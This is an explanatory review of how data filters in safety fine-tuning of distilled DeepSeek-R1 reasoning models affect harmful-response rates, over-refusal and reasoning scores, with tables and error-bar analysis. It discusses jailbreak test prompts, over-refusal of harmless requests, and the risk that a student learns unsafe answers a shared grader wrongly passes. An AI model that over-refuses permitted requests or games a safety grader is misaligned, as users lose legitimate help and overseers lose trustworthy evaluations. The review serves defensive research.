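# Which data filters improve safety fine-tuning of reasoning models

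## Safety reasoning data and how a filter's effect is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called the trace, before it gives a final answer. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-known open example. It puts its trace between tags, so anyone running the model can read the reasoning separately from the answer. This training greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming, but many of the resulting models answered harmful requests that ordinary chat models refuse.

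One remedy is to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on synthetic examples in which a model reasons about a request before refusing or answering it. The builders of these datasets discard much of what they generate, using filters, which are rules for deciding which examples to keep. Some filters remove 20% of the examples and others remove 95%. An experiment is needed to find out whether filtering makes the trained model safer, and how much it increases refusals of harmless questions or weakens reasoning.

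### Why the distilled R1 models answered harmful requests

The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most groups to fine-tune. Safety researchers have mostly worked with six smaller models that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training a student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them mathematics and code.

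R1's training ended with a round of reinforcement learning in which a reward model scored its output for harm. That reward model had been trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The six students did not go through this round, and five of them also started from base models without safety training. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter student responded safely to 36.4% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test, compared with 84.7% for the full R1.

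Learning to reason also seems to weaken a model's earlier safety training. The 70-billion-parameter student began as a chat model with thorough safety training, and when Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two, it judged the original safer more often than the student. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models were less safe after distillation on every test. But the loss can be small. On a Chinese-language test of recognising risky content, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports 74.0% for the distilled models and 76.2% for their undistilled counterparts.

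These models can often recognise harm. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to hold a large event without the police knowing. R1 notes in its trace that the plan may be illegal, then recommends encrypted messaging apps in its answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that R1 is aware of the harm but hasn't been given a specification of how to respond to it. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues is consistent with this. When they forced the 7-billion-parameter student to answer without a trace, its safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. They also labelled traces and answers separately. Only 1.7% of StrongREJECT responses from the R1 family had a safe trace and an unsafe answer, while 34.8% were unsafe in both. This is a correlation, but it makes the trace a sensible place to intervene.

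Supervised fine-tuning does so directly. Each training example consists of a prompt *x*, a trace and an answer. With *y* for the trace and answer joined together, training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes each successive token of the trace and answer more probable given everything before it. The sum leaves out the prompt, so the student learns to respond to harmful requests and not to write them. The trace does matter here. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained students on the same examples with the traces cut out, and the average safety rate fell from 93.3% to 79.2% for a 7-billion-parameter student and from 90.3% to 54.1% for one of 1.5 billion.

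### From raw prompts to a training set

Three datasets appear often in this literature. SafeChain, from Jiang and colleagues, has 40,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, with responses generated by the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It includes a prompt only if a safety classifier judged all five responses sampled for it to be safe.

STAR-1, from Wang and colleagues, pairs just 1,000 harmful prompts with traces in which R1 reasons through a written safety policy. Each example had to get full marks from a judge, meaning a general language model (here GPT-4o) prompted to score examples against written criteria.

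Zhang and colleagues trained the RealSafe-R1 family of models on R1's responses to 15,000 harmful prompts. They instructed R1 to refuse anything clearly illegal or unethical, then dropped every response that lacked an explicit refusal.

Wang and colleagues built STAR-1 using all the usual steps. They collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, and R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each prompt, given the policy for its category. The judge passed 2,368 of the results. To balance the dataset, the team then removed examples from over-represented categories and sources until 1,000 were left. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter student on those took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

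How much computing a filter wastes depends largely on its place in this sequence. Deduplication runs on bare prompts, before the teacher has written any responses, so discarding a prompt wastes very little. The judge runs after the teacher, and its yield, the share of examples it keeps, was 5.8%, so Wang and colleagues needed about 17 teacher responses and 17 judgements for each example that passed. Balancing comes last, and in STAR-1 it removed more than half of the examples that had passed every earlier filter.

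### The tests, and which way their numbers run

Researchers mostly measure harmfulness with four sets of prompts. StrongREJECT has 313 plainly harmful requests, and JailbreakBench has another 100. WildChat is a corpus of real conversations with ChatGPT, from which researchers pick harmful prompts (370 for the STAR-1 tests and 254 for the RealSafe-R1 tests). WildJailbreak is harder because a language model has rewritten each request using tricks taken from real users. The SafeChain and STAR-1 tests each use 250 of its prompts.

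A classifier or a judge then labels every response, with some error. Jiang and colleagues tested four automatic graders on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama-Guard, the safety classifier in both of those papers, did best, agreeing with human labels on 88.2% of them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the output could raise the share of harmful answers a judge misses by as much as 24 percentage points. Scores from different graders are therefore not interchangeable.

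Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and the usual test for it is XSTest. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Wang and colleagues count a partial refusal as half a success, while Zhang and colleagues report full and partial refusals separately.

The common tests of reasoning ability are MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school competition), GPQA Diamond (198 very hard science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems, 166 of them in the RealSafe-R1 tests). The score is the share of problems the model gets right in one attempt, often averaged over several attempts.

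Papers report harmfulness in opposite directions, which makes their tables easy to misread. The SafeChain and STAR-1 papers report safety rates, where higher is better. Other papers report the complement, called the harmful-response rate or, when the prompts are deliberate attacks, the attack success rate. A safety rate of 87.6% is therefore a harmful-response rate of 12.4%. StrongREJECT also has its own grading scale, from 0 to 1, for how far a response complies with the harmful request. Lower is better, and the score does not convert into either rate. The arrows in a table can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues mark refusal of XSTest's unsafe prompts as better when lower in one table and, correctly, as better when higher in another.

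### What a clean comparison needs

An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one component and holds the rest fixed. To ablate a filter, researchers generate one pool of examples, draw one training set from it with the filter and another without, and fine-tune identical student models on each. The teacher model, its instructions and the training recipe must be the same for both.

The filtered and unfiltered training sets also have to be the same size. The STAR-1 recipe makes 40 weight updates on 1,000 examples, and the same number of passes over the unfiltered 41,000 would make about 1,600. A student trained on the larger set would see more data and move much further from its starting point, so any difference in results could come from the filter, the amount of training, or both. Training the comparison student on a random 1,000 examples from the unfiltered pool avoids this problem.

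Matching the prompts is harder because a filter that discards examples also changes which prompts remain. For example, a judge might fail most of the traces on borderline requests and leave mostly easy ones. Either of two designs is legitimate. Drawing both training sets from the same pool measures the filter's full effect, including the change in prompts, while using the same prompts in both sets, with a better or worse trace for each, isolates the effect of trace quality.

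A filter's measured effect also depends on the control. If high-scoring examples beat mediocre ones, the score carries some information. Comparing high-scoring examples with a random sample is more useful for deciding whether to pay for a judge.

Ideally, the grader used in testing is also a different model from the filter. Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard for both, so a student could score better by learning to give unsafe responses that Llama-Guard wrongly passes. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by filtering with GPT-4o and testing with Llama-Guard.

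Comparisons between finished datasets meet almost none of these conditions:

| | SafeChain | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 40,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 22,112 | none | none |
| Source of prompts | WildJailbreak | 18 safety datasets | PKU-SafeRLHF, JailbreakV-28k |
| Teacher | 70B R1 student | R1 | R1 |
| Instruction to teacher | none reported | safety policy for the category | refuse evident risks |
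| Filter | five safe responses of five | full marks from judge | explicit refusal |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues compared their own 8-billion-parameter student with one trained on SafeChain. Their student fully refused 87.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 25.0% for the SafeChain student. It also refused 35.6% of the safe prompts, compared with 0.4%. More than half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless, whereas Zhang and colleagues' training data lacked harmless examples. That difference, the instruction to refuse and the refusal filter could each have raised their student's refusal rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

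Matching two datasets on one factor does little to isolate the filter's effect. Wang and colleagues cut SafeChain to a random 1,000 examples to match STAR-1's size, and STAR-1 still led by 25.2 points in average safety rate. But the two datasets also differed in their prompts, teacher, policy and filter.

SafeChain's training prompts come from WildJailbreak, which also supplies one of the tests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, warn that training and testing on similar prompts makes a model look more robust than it is. Both students in an ablation would share that advantage, but in a comparison between datasets only the student trained on SafeChain has it.

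### How large a difference has to be

Even a well-controlled comparison can show a difference by chance. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent test items, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of it.

AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a student that solves 40% of them, the standard error of a single run is about 9 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from the random seed alone. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

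SafeChain's measured effect on AIME accuracy changed from a gain to a loss when the model was tested differently. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and their 8-billion-parameter student went from 16.7% to 43.3% after training. Guo and colleagues warn that greedy decoding makes long reasoning repetitive and the results unstable. They had measured the same student, before any safety training, at 50.4%, averaged over 64 sampled answers per problem. When Zhang and colleagues averaged several samples per problem, the SafeChain student scored 40.5%, against 50.6% for the original.

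Wang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student responded safely to 84.8% of 250 WildJailbreak prompts after training on high-scoring examples, and to 70.4% after training on middling ones. The standard errors are 2.3 and 2.9 points, and the square root of the sum of their squares gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the difference. The 14.4-point gap is nearly four times that, with a 95% range of roughly 7 to 22 points, so sampling of the test prompts is very unlikely to explain it. But on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, two students that over-refuse about 10% of the time have to differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

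The two students answered the same prompts, but this calculation treats them as if they had answered different ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the error from the prompt-by-prompt differences, which usually makes it smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments that also average repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller. Readers cannot calculate prompt-by-prompt differences from published percentages alone, so they have to use the wider range.

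Results also vary between training runs, and adding test prompts doesn't reduce that variation. Most studies of safety data train each variant once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for the same fine-tune run with three different random seeds. That spread was wider than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. The study trained a much larger model to reason in Greek, so the figure may not apply to small safety fine-tunes, but it is a good reason to distrust a gap of a few points between two single runs. The WildJailbreak gap seems more reliable because it also appears, at 13.6 points, in a 7-billion-parameter student. However, both students learned from the same two sets of 1,000 examples, so any chance difference between those sets would affect both results.

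## Judge scores: comparing high-scoring with middling traces

Wang and colleagues drew both sets from their pool of 40,961 examples. GPT-4o had given full marks to every example in one set and middling marks to those in the other. Comparing the sets provides the most direct evidence on whether a judge's scores identify better safety training data, so it matters what GPT-4o was scoring and how else the sets differed.

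### What GPT-4o scored

For each example, GPT-4o read the request, the trace, the answer and the safety policy for the request's category. It then gave three scores from 0 to 10.

The safety compliance score covers both the trace and the answer. A 10 means the response is fully safe and ethical, an 8 or 9 means it has slightly risky wording, and a 6 or 7 means it has minor harmful elements that the rest of the response largely mitigates.

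Policy relevancy measures how the trace uses the policy. To score 10, a trace must apply only the rules relevant to the request and use their content instead of just naming the policy. One or two unnecessary mentions of a rule lower the score to 8.

The reasoning accuracy score measures whether the trace is logical, coherent and consistent with the answer. Minor gaps or missing steps lower the score to 8 or 9.

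Wang and colleagues kept only the 5.8% of examples that scored 10 for safety, relevancy and reasoning. Many of the rejected examples may have been harmless. The paper illustrates the scoring with a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details. R1 cites a rule from the privacy policy and refuses, and GPT-4o gives the response 9 for safety, 7 for relevancy and 8 for reasoning. These scores are too low to pass, although it is hard to see what a student model would learn from the response that is dangerous. The relevancy score partly measures whether R1 followed instructions, because Wang and colleagues had told it to cite the relevant excerpts and leave out the rest.

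Some indirect evidence suggests that relevancy accounts for many of the rejections. The same team had R1 answer 1,000 harmless requests and again required full marks from GPT-4o on three criteria, none of which concerned citing a policy, and 915 answers passed. The comparison is loose, because the scale ran only from 1 to 5 and harmless requests are easier to answer safely. Wang and colleagues released the full pool with GPT-4o's scores, which should allow a proper check.

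### The direct test

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 students on each set. Both sets have 1,000 examples from the pool. The top-scoring set is STAR-1, and the middling set has an average score of 7.7. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each student answered safely.

| Test (prompts) | 1.5B, top-scoring | 1.5B, middling | Gap | 7B, top-scoring | 7B, middling | Gap |
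|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313) | 93.3 | 72.8 | 20.5 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 5.7 |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 96.0 | 81.0 | 15.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 6.0 |
| WildChat (370) | 87.0 | 79.7 | 7.3 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 |
| WildJailbreak (250) | 84.8 | 70.4 | 14.4 | 87.6 | 74.0 | 13.6 |
| Average | 90.3 | 76.0 | 14.3 | 93.3 | 83.9 | 9.4 |

Students trained on top-scoring examples gave roughly 60% fewer harmful responses than those trained on middling ones. The average harmful-response rate was 9.7% against 24.0% for the smaller student and 6.7% against 16.1% for the larger. These averages weight each test equally, although JailbreakBench has far fewer prompts than WildChat. Pooling all 1,033 prompts gives similar gaps, about 14 points for the smaller student and 10 for the larger.

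Sampling of the test prompts is unlikely to explain most of these gaps, because seven of the eight are at least 2.7 standard errors wide. The eighth, for the 7-billion-parameter student on JailbreakBench, is the difference between two unsafe responses and eight, or just under two standard errors.

The smaller student gained most on the plainly harmful requests of StrongREJECT. The larger one already handled 93.3% of those safely after training on middling examples, so it had little left to gain there. Its largest gains were on WildJailbreak and WildChat. For stronger students, trace quality might therefore matter mainly on harder prompts. Wang and colleagues trained students of up to 32 billion parameters on STAR-1 but ran this comparison only on the two smallest, which is too few to establish a trend.

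The middling set still produced about three quarters of the top-scoring set's improvement for the smaller student and about four fifths for the larger. Before any safety training, the smaller student averaged 35.8% and the larger 45.4%. The middling set raised these averages by 40.2 and 38.5 points, and the top-scoring set raised them by 54.5 and 47.9.

It also did better than the top-scoring answers with their traces removed, by 21.9 points for the smaller student and 4.7 for the larger. For the smaller student in particular, having a trace to learn from seems to matter more than how highly GPT-4o rated it.

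Training on top-scoring rather than middling traces made no clear difference to reasoning ability. The smaller student averaged 43.0% across five tests after training on the top-scoring set and 41.6% after the middling one. Nearly all of that gap comes from GPQA Diamond, where the difference is 12 questions out of 198, or 1.3 standard errors. The larger student averaged 57.4% with the top-scoring set and 57.7% with the middling one. It did slightly better with top-scoring examples on the mathematics tests and slightly worse on science and programming, but chance could explain each difference. The tests are too small to rule out a real effect of a point or two.

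### What else could explain the safety gap

Responses with the same average score can have different flaws. A response that scores 10 for safety, 10 for reasoning and 3 for relevancy averages 7.7, as does one that scores 7 for safety and 8 for each of the others. The first is safe but cites the policy badly, and the second contains some harmful material.

If the students trained on middling traces were less safe because some of their examples were harmful, a safety classifier could remove those examples much more cheaply than GPT-4o. If they were less safe because their traces cited the wrong rules or reasoned poorly, the more detailed scoring is worth having. Wang and colleagues didn't filter on one criterion at a time, so their results fit either explanation.

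The experiment also didn't test intermediate thresholds. Accepting 9 or above on every criterion would keep more examples, and the larger set might train a student just as well. Because the experiment compared only traces scoring 10 with traces averaging 7.7, it can't show whether safety improves steadily with the score or levels off in between.

The two sets may also have differed in their mix of prompts. After scoring, Wang and colleagues balanced the top-scoring set across harm categories and sources, but they describe the middling set only by its scores. If the middling set had fewer requests about crime, for example, models trained on it might do worse on tests with many such requests, whatever the quality of the traces. The measured gap therefore includes any benefit from balancing. The paper's AAAI 2026 version reports the same numbers for this comparison and adds no new ablation of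 the scoring filter.

The most important missing measurement is over-refusal among students trained on the middling set. A student that refuses everything gets a perfect safety rate, so a higher rate could partly reflect a greater readiness to refuse. Before Wang and colleagues added benign examples to the training data, two students trained on the top-scoring set complied with an average of only 68.9% of XSTest's safe prompts. If the middling-set students complied with 80%, some of the gap in safety rates would come from a difference in caution, and a builder might prefer the middling-set students for some uses.

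Students trained on the middling set also did better than those trained on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, by 9.9 points for the smaller student and 16.8 for the larger. Wang and colleagues credit their policy-based reasoning for this. But the two sets also had different prompts and teachers, and only about 450 of 1,000 random SafeChain examples would have harmful prompts, compared with all or nearly all of the middling set. On WildChat, both students trained on the middling set were slightly behind their SafeChain counterparts.

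None of this lead can be due to the judge, because the SafeChain examples had all passed that dataset's own filter, while STAR-1's filter would have thrown away most of the middling examples. If anything, the result suggests that the choice of prompts, teacher and instructions can matter more than filtering.

### The missing random sample

Wang and colleagues didn't train a student on 1,000 random examples from the pool, so their experiment doesn't measure how much selecting examples with a judge improves on random selection.

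The measured gap between the high-scoring and middling sets could be larger or smaller than the gap between the high-scoring set and a random sample. If the typical example in the pool scores above 7.7, a student trained on a random sample would probably be safer than one trained on the middling set, and the gain from using the judge would be smaller than the 14.3 and 9.4 points in the table. If the typical example scores below 7.7, the gain would be larger. The 5.8% yield doesn't show which is the case, since a pool of mostly 9s and a pool of mostly 5s could both have that yield.

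The experiment would require few resources. Wang and colleagues have made the pool public, so it needs no new teacher responses or judgements. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student in 45 minutes. At that rate, a dozen training runs would take nine hours, and a dozen is enough to try several random draws with several seeds for each. However, nobody seems to have published the result, and the nearest studies each lack part of what is needed.

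*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a judge as one of several ways to cut down a safety training set of 40,000 examples. Training on the full set reduced attack success rates from 19–38% to 1–2.5%, and training on 5,616 examples selected by the judge achieved similar results. This is good evidence that most of the 40,000 examples were unnecessary, but not that the judge chose well, because a random 5,616 might have done the same.

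*DataRx* (2026) compares selected safety examples with random ones, but it selects "safety-critical" examples without relying on a judge's score. It also differs in setting, mixing the safety examples into training for ordinary tasks such as mathematics to stop a model from losing its existing safety.

With random examples from the BeaverTails dataset, attack success rates were 59.2% for a Llama 3 model and 50.1% for a Qwen2.5 model. With selected examples, they were 13.7% and 12.3%. But with random examples from another dataset, Aegis, the average rate was only 7.5% for one of the models tested, which leaves much less room for selection to improve it. How much a filter improves on random selection evidently depends on the quality of the original pool. R1 was given the relevant policy when it wrote the STAR-1 responses, so that pool may be fairly clean, and random examples from it could do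 well.

*DataRx* also found that choosing the longest safety examples, a plausible selection rule, sometimes made models less safe, perhaps because a longer response doesn't necessarily contain a stronger refusal. A filter can therefore be worse than no filter, which is another reason to include a random control.

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the control that STAR-1 lacks, but on mathematics and science data. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (science). They then ranked the solutions in two ways. One ranking used scores from DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, for qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. The other used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores from the internal activations of a much smaller model.

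They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student on the top 10% of each ranking, then the top 20% and so on, and compared it with students trained on random subsets. Selecting data with either the judge or the probe generally worked better than selecting it at random, apart from some fluctuation at middling subset sizes.

Accuracy tended to rise at first, fall as lower-ranked solutions were added, and recover once the training set was large. A threshold that works well for 1,000 examples may therefore be too strict for a larger set, although this design changes size and quality together.

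These results make it more plausible that judging helps with safety traces, but they don't transfer directly. A judge of mathematics can remove wrong solutions, and some of these pools contained many. On GPQA, DeepSeek-V3 gave about three quarters of the solutions 1 or 2 out of 5 for logic. A safety judge working on R1's policy-guided responses may have far fewer outright failures to catch. The students were also ordinary chat models, and Li and colleagues tested them on solving problems, not on refusing harmful requests.

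### Judge calls per training example

GPT-4o gave all three scores for an example in one call. Scoring took roughly 17 calls for each example that passed. Balancing then removed more than half of those examples, which raised the figure to 41 calls for each of the 1,000 in the final dataset. Sorting the prompts into categories took roughly another 41 GPT-4o calls per final example.

Generating the responses probably took more compute than judging them, since R1 had to write a full trace and answer for every example the judge read. R1 wrote 41 responses for each one in the final set. A random set of 1,000 would have needed only 1,000 responses and no judging. Without a random control, it is unclear whether generating the extra responses and scoring the pool were worthwhile.

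A team that wanted only 1,000 top-scoring examples, without balancing, could stop as soon as it had them. At STAR-1's yield, that would take about 17,300 responses and as many judgements, 42% of the number STAR-1 actually used. A looser threshold would reduce both further, but because there are no results between 7.7 and 10, anyone copying the method may generate and judge more responses than necessary.

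The probe that Li and colleagues tested might reduce the need for a large judge. It needed fewer than 100 training examples at each score level, and students trained on its selections did about as well as those trained on DeepSeek-V3's. But it didn't transfer well between datasets. They measured its agreement with DeepSeek-V3 on a high-or-low rating using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. For a probe built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, F1 ranged from 72% to 93% on problems from the dataset that supplied its training examples, but fell to between 24% and 63% when the probe was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse. A team using a probe on safety traces would first have to score a sample of those traces with a large judge, and would still need the teacher to write every response.

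## Safety classifiers: keeping prompts whose sampled answers all pass

STAR-1's judge scored three qualities, only one of which was safety. A safety classifier has a simpler task. It reads a prompt and a response and labels the response safe or unsafe. It can also be much smaller than GPT-4o (Llama-Guard-3 has 8 billion parameters), which makes it practical to run several times per prompt, as SafeChain did.

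### How SafeChain applies the rule

Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 12,500 from each of its four types. Plain harmful prompts ask directly for something dangerous, and adversarial harmful prompts wrap such a request in a jailbreak. Plain benign prompts are harmless but touch on sensitive topics or share keywords with harmful prompts. Adversarial benign prompts look like jailbreaks but have no harmful intent.

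R1-70B, the largest of the distilled R1 models, then wrote five responses to every prompt. The team kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard labelled all five responses safe, which is the five-of-five rule. Finally, they picked one of the five at random as the training example for each kept prompt, which gave 40,000 examples.

They fine-tuned the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 students on the filtered data. The first two rows below give the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts, and the third gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that the student refused.

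| Test | R1-7B before | R1-7B after | R1-8B before | R1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe responses | 36.4 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 62.3 |
| WildJailbreak, safe responses | 49.6 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 62.8 |
| XSTest, refusals of safe prompts | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The four safety gains range from 11.6 to 17.0 points, and each is at least 2.6 standard errors, so chance in the test prompts is unlikely to explain them. Over-refusal increased by three refusals out of 250 for one student and one for the other, which is too few to distinguish from noise. The students were still far from safe after training. R1-7B gave unsafe responses to almost half of the StrongREJECT prompts.

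Jiang and colleagues didn't train a student on unfiltered responses, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the filter. Their only other training set paired the same 40,000 prompts with short answers from GPT-3.5, so its prompts had been through the same selection.

Jiang and colleagues ran one experiment in which every training example was safe but the source of the responses changed. They replaced 20% of R1-70B's responses with safe ones written by R1-7B, then trained R1-7B on the mixture. Its safety rate was 43.8% on StrongREJECT and 54.0% on WildJailbreak, compared with 53.4% and 61.2% after training on the original dataset. Replacing 25% gave 41.9% and 54.8%. Swapping a fifth of the responses lost more than half of the gain on both tests, although the paper presents the mixture as an alternative that takes less compute and keeps the improvement. These are single runs, and the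 drop on WildJailbreak is small enough to be chance. Still, the result suggests that responses with the same "safe" label can differ a lot in their effect on training.

### Which prompts survive

Let *a* be the probability that a response to a given prompt passes the classifier. If the five samples are independent, then

$$P(\text{prompt survives}) = a^5.$$

The fifth power of *a* falls quickly as *a* drops below 1. The table shows the percentage of prompts kept under the five-of-five rule and two looser rules.

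| *a* | Sample one, keep if it passes | Sample five, keep if all pass | Sample five, keep if any pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 95 | >99.9 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 59 | >99.9 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 17 | 99.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 3 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.2 | 83 |

Suppose a generator's answers pass the classifier 90% of the time on one prompt and 50% of the time on another. A filter that samples one answer per prompt is 1.8 times as likely to keep the first prompt as the second, while a filter that requires all five sampled answers to pass is about 19 times as likely. The five-of-five rule therefore keeps mostly prompts that the generator already handles well and removes most borderline requests, from which a student model might learn the most.

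Jiang and colleagues also used the five-of-five criterion to test R1-70B. On a sample of 60 StrongREJECT prompts, 60.0% of its responses were safe, but only 33.3% of the prompts got five safe responses. On 50 WildJailbreak prompts, the figures were 71.6% and 52.0%.

If all prompts were equally difficult, 8% and 19% of them would have passed. The real figures are higher because R1-70B answers some prompts safely nearly every time and others only occasionally. By the same numbers, the failing prompts in both samples averaged about two safe responses out of five. Filtering responses instead of prompts could have kept many of these safe responses. A majority rule, requiring at least three safe responses out of five, would have kept 60% of the StrongREJECT prompts and 74% of the WildJailbreak ones.

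SafeChain's final counts show the same tendency between types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Drawn | In SafeChain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 12,500 | 8,591 | 68.7% |
| Adversarial harmful | 12,500 | 9,297 | 74.4% |
| Plain benign | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88.4% |
| Adversarial benign | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88.4% |

Harmful prompts fell modestly, from half of the pool to 45% of the dataset, but these counts can't show whether the filter also shifted each type towards easier prompts. Plain harmful requests passed the filter less often than jailbreaks, which is surprising but fits R1-70B's lower safety rate on StrongREJECT. Both harmful types passed much more often than the test prompts did, so the training prompts were probably easier for R1-70B.

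These shares may not be the filter's true pass rates. The filtered set has exactly 40,000 examples, including exactly 11,056 of each benign type, and these numbers seem unlikely to be a coincidence. The team may have kept every surviving harmful prompt and then split the remaining 22,112 places equally between the two benign types, although the paper describes no such step. In that case, the filter passed at least 88.4% of each benign type, and the gap between the harmful and benign pass rates was wider than the table shows.

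The rule also does not check for helpfulness. Llama-Guard would normally classify a refusal as safe even if the question was harmless, so a benign prompt with five needless refusals could pass. *STAR-S* (2026), a method in which a model repeatedly generates its own safety reasoning data, uses a moderation model to keep refusals of harmful requests and compliant answers to benign ones.

### The rule when a model generates its own data

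*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the five-of-five rule. The student writes its own training responses instead of learning from a larger teacher. Only for harmful prompts, it first gets the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Llama-Guard-3 checks one response per prompt and discards the unsafe ones. The student then trains on the remaining responses with the instruction removed, so it learns to refuse without being told to.

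For comparison, Lee and colleagues generated data without the instruction and filtered it with SafeChain's five-of-five rule. They report a safety average, which is the mean of the harmful-response rates on StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and HarmBench (another set of harmful requests) and the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts. Lower is better. The results for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, were:

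| Qwen3-8B | Safety average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% |
| No instruction, five-of-five rule | 21.3% |
| Instruction to refuse, one response checked | 4.5% |

The 1.7-point worsening could be noise, but there is no sign of the improvement that safety training is supposed to bring.

A result in the paper's theory section helps to explain why. When a model trains on its own accepted responses to a prompt, the target is its original distribution of responses with the rejected ones removed. Lee and colleagues measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Here it has a simple form:

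$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{accepted responses} \,\|\, \text{all responses}) = -\ln a.$$

The distance is 0.69 for a prompt at *a* = 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. If a model nearly always answers a prompt safely, training on its own safe answers changes it very little. The five-of-five rule keeps mostly such prompts and discards the ones the model could learn more from.

This argument is weaker for SafeChain because its generator and student are different models. A prompt that is easy for R1-70B can be hard for R1-7B, which gave five safe responses to only 15.0% of the StrongREJECT sample, less than half of R1-70B's share. That may be why SafeChain improved its students even though the same rule did not improve Qwen3-8B. The poor results from mixing in R1-7B's own responses are also consistent with this explanation.

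The two training sets differ in how the responses were generated as well as in the filter, so the gap between 21.3% and 4.5% can't be attributed to the five-of-five rule alone. The instruction to refuse probably accounts for most of it. When Qwen3-8B was given that instruction, Llama-Guard-3 rejected only 0.16% of its responses to harmful prompts. If each response fails at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in five is at most 0.8%, so applying the five-of-five rule to the instructed responses would have produced nearly the same dataset. It is still unclear whether Qwen3-8B would have improved without the instruction under a looser filter. To find out, Lee and colleagues would have needed a third training set, with uninstructed responses checked one at a time.

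The comparison is also limited because all the prompts came from SafeChain, which had already filtered them with the five-of-five rule using R1-70B's responses. Both training sets therefore lacked prompts that R1-70B often answered unsafely.

In tests on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, putting the instruction after the prompt worked about as well as putting it before. Two versions that asked the model to evaluate the risks or examine the harmful intent before refusing gave clearly worse safety scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning steps weaken the refusal. Reasoning ability was about the same with all four versions.

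The filter removed very few of the larger models' responses. It removed more from weaker models, including 4.8% of responses to harmful prompts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student. But Lee and colleagues don't report training any of these models on unfiltered instructed responses, so the effect of removing even 12.9% is unmeasured.

### Llama-Guard as both filter and grader

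Unsafe answers that a classifier wrongly passes end up in the training data. Jiang and colleagues chose Llama-Guard after testing graders on 360 responses from six reasoning models to 60 StrongREJECT prompts. Human annotators marked 88 responses "unsure", and the team excluded them. Llama-Guard agreed with the human labels on 88.2% of the remaining 272, only eight more responses than the next best grader, GPT-4o-mini with StrongREJECT's scoring rubric.

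The 88.2% probably overstates how well the classifier would work as a filter, because a filter also has to decide on unclear cases. The trial also covered only plain harmful requests, and about four fifths of SafeChain's prompts are of other types.

Llama-Guard disagreed with the humans on 32 responses. The paper's accuracy, F1 score and correlation imply that it passed 29 of the 128 unsafe responses (23%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 144 safe ones. For a filter, passing an unsafe response is worse than flagging a safe one, which only discards a good example.

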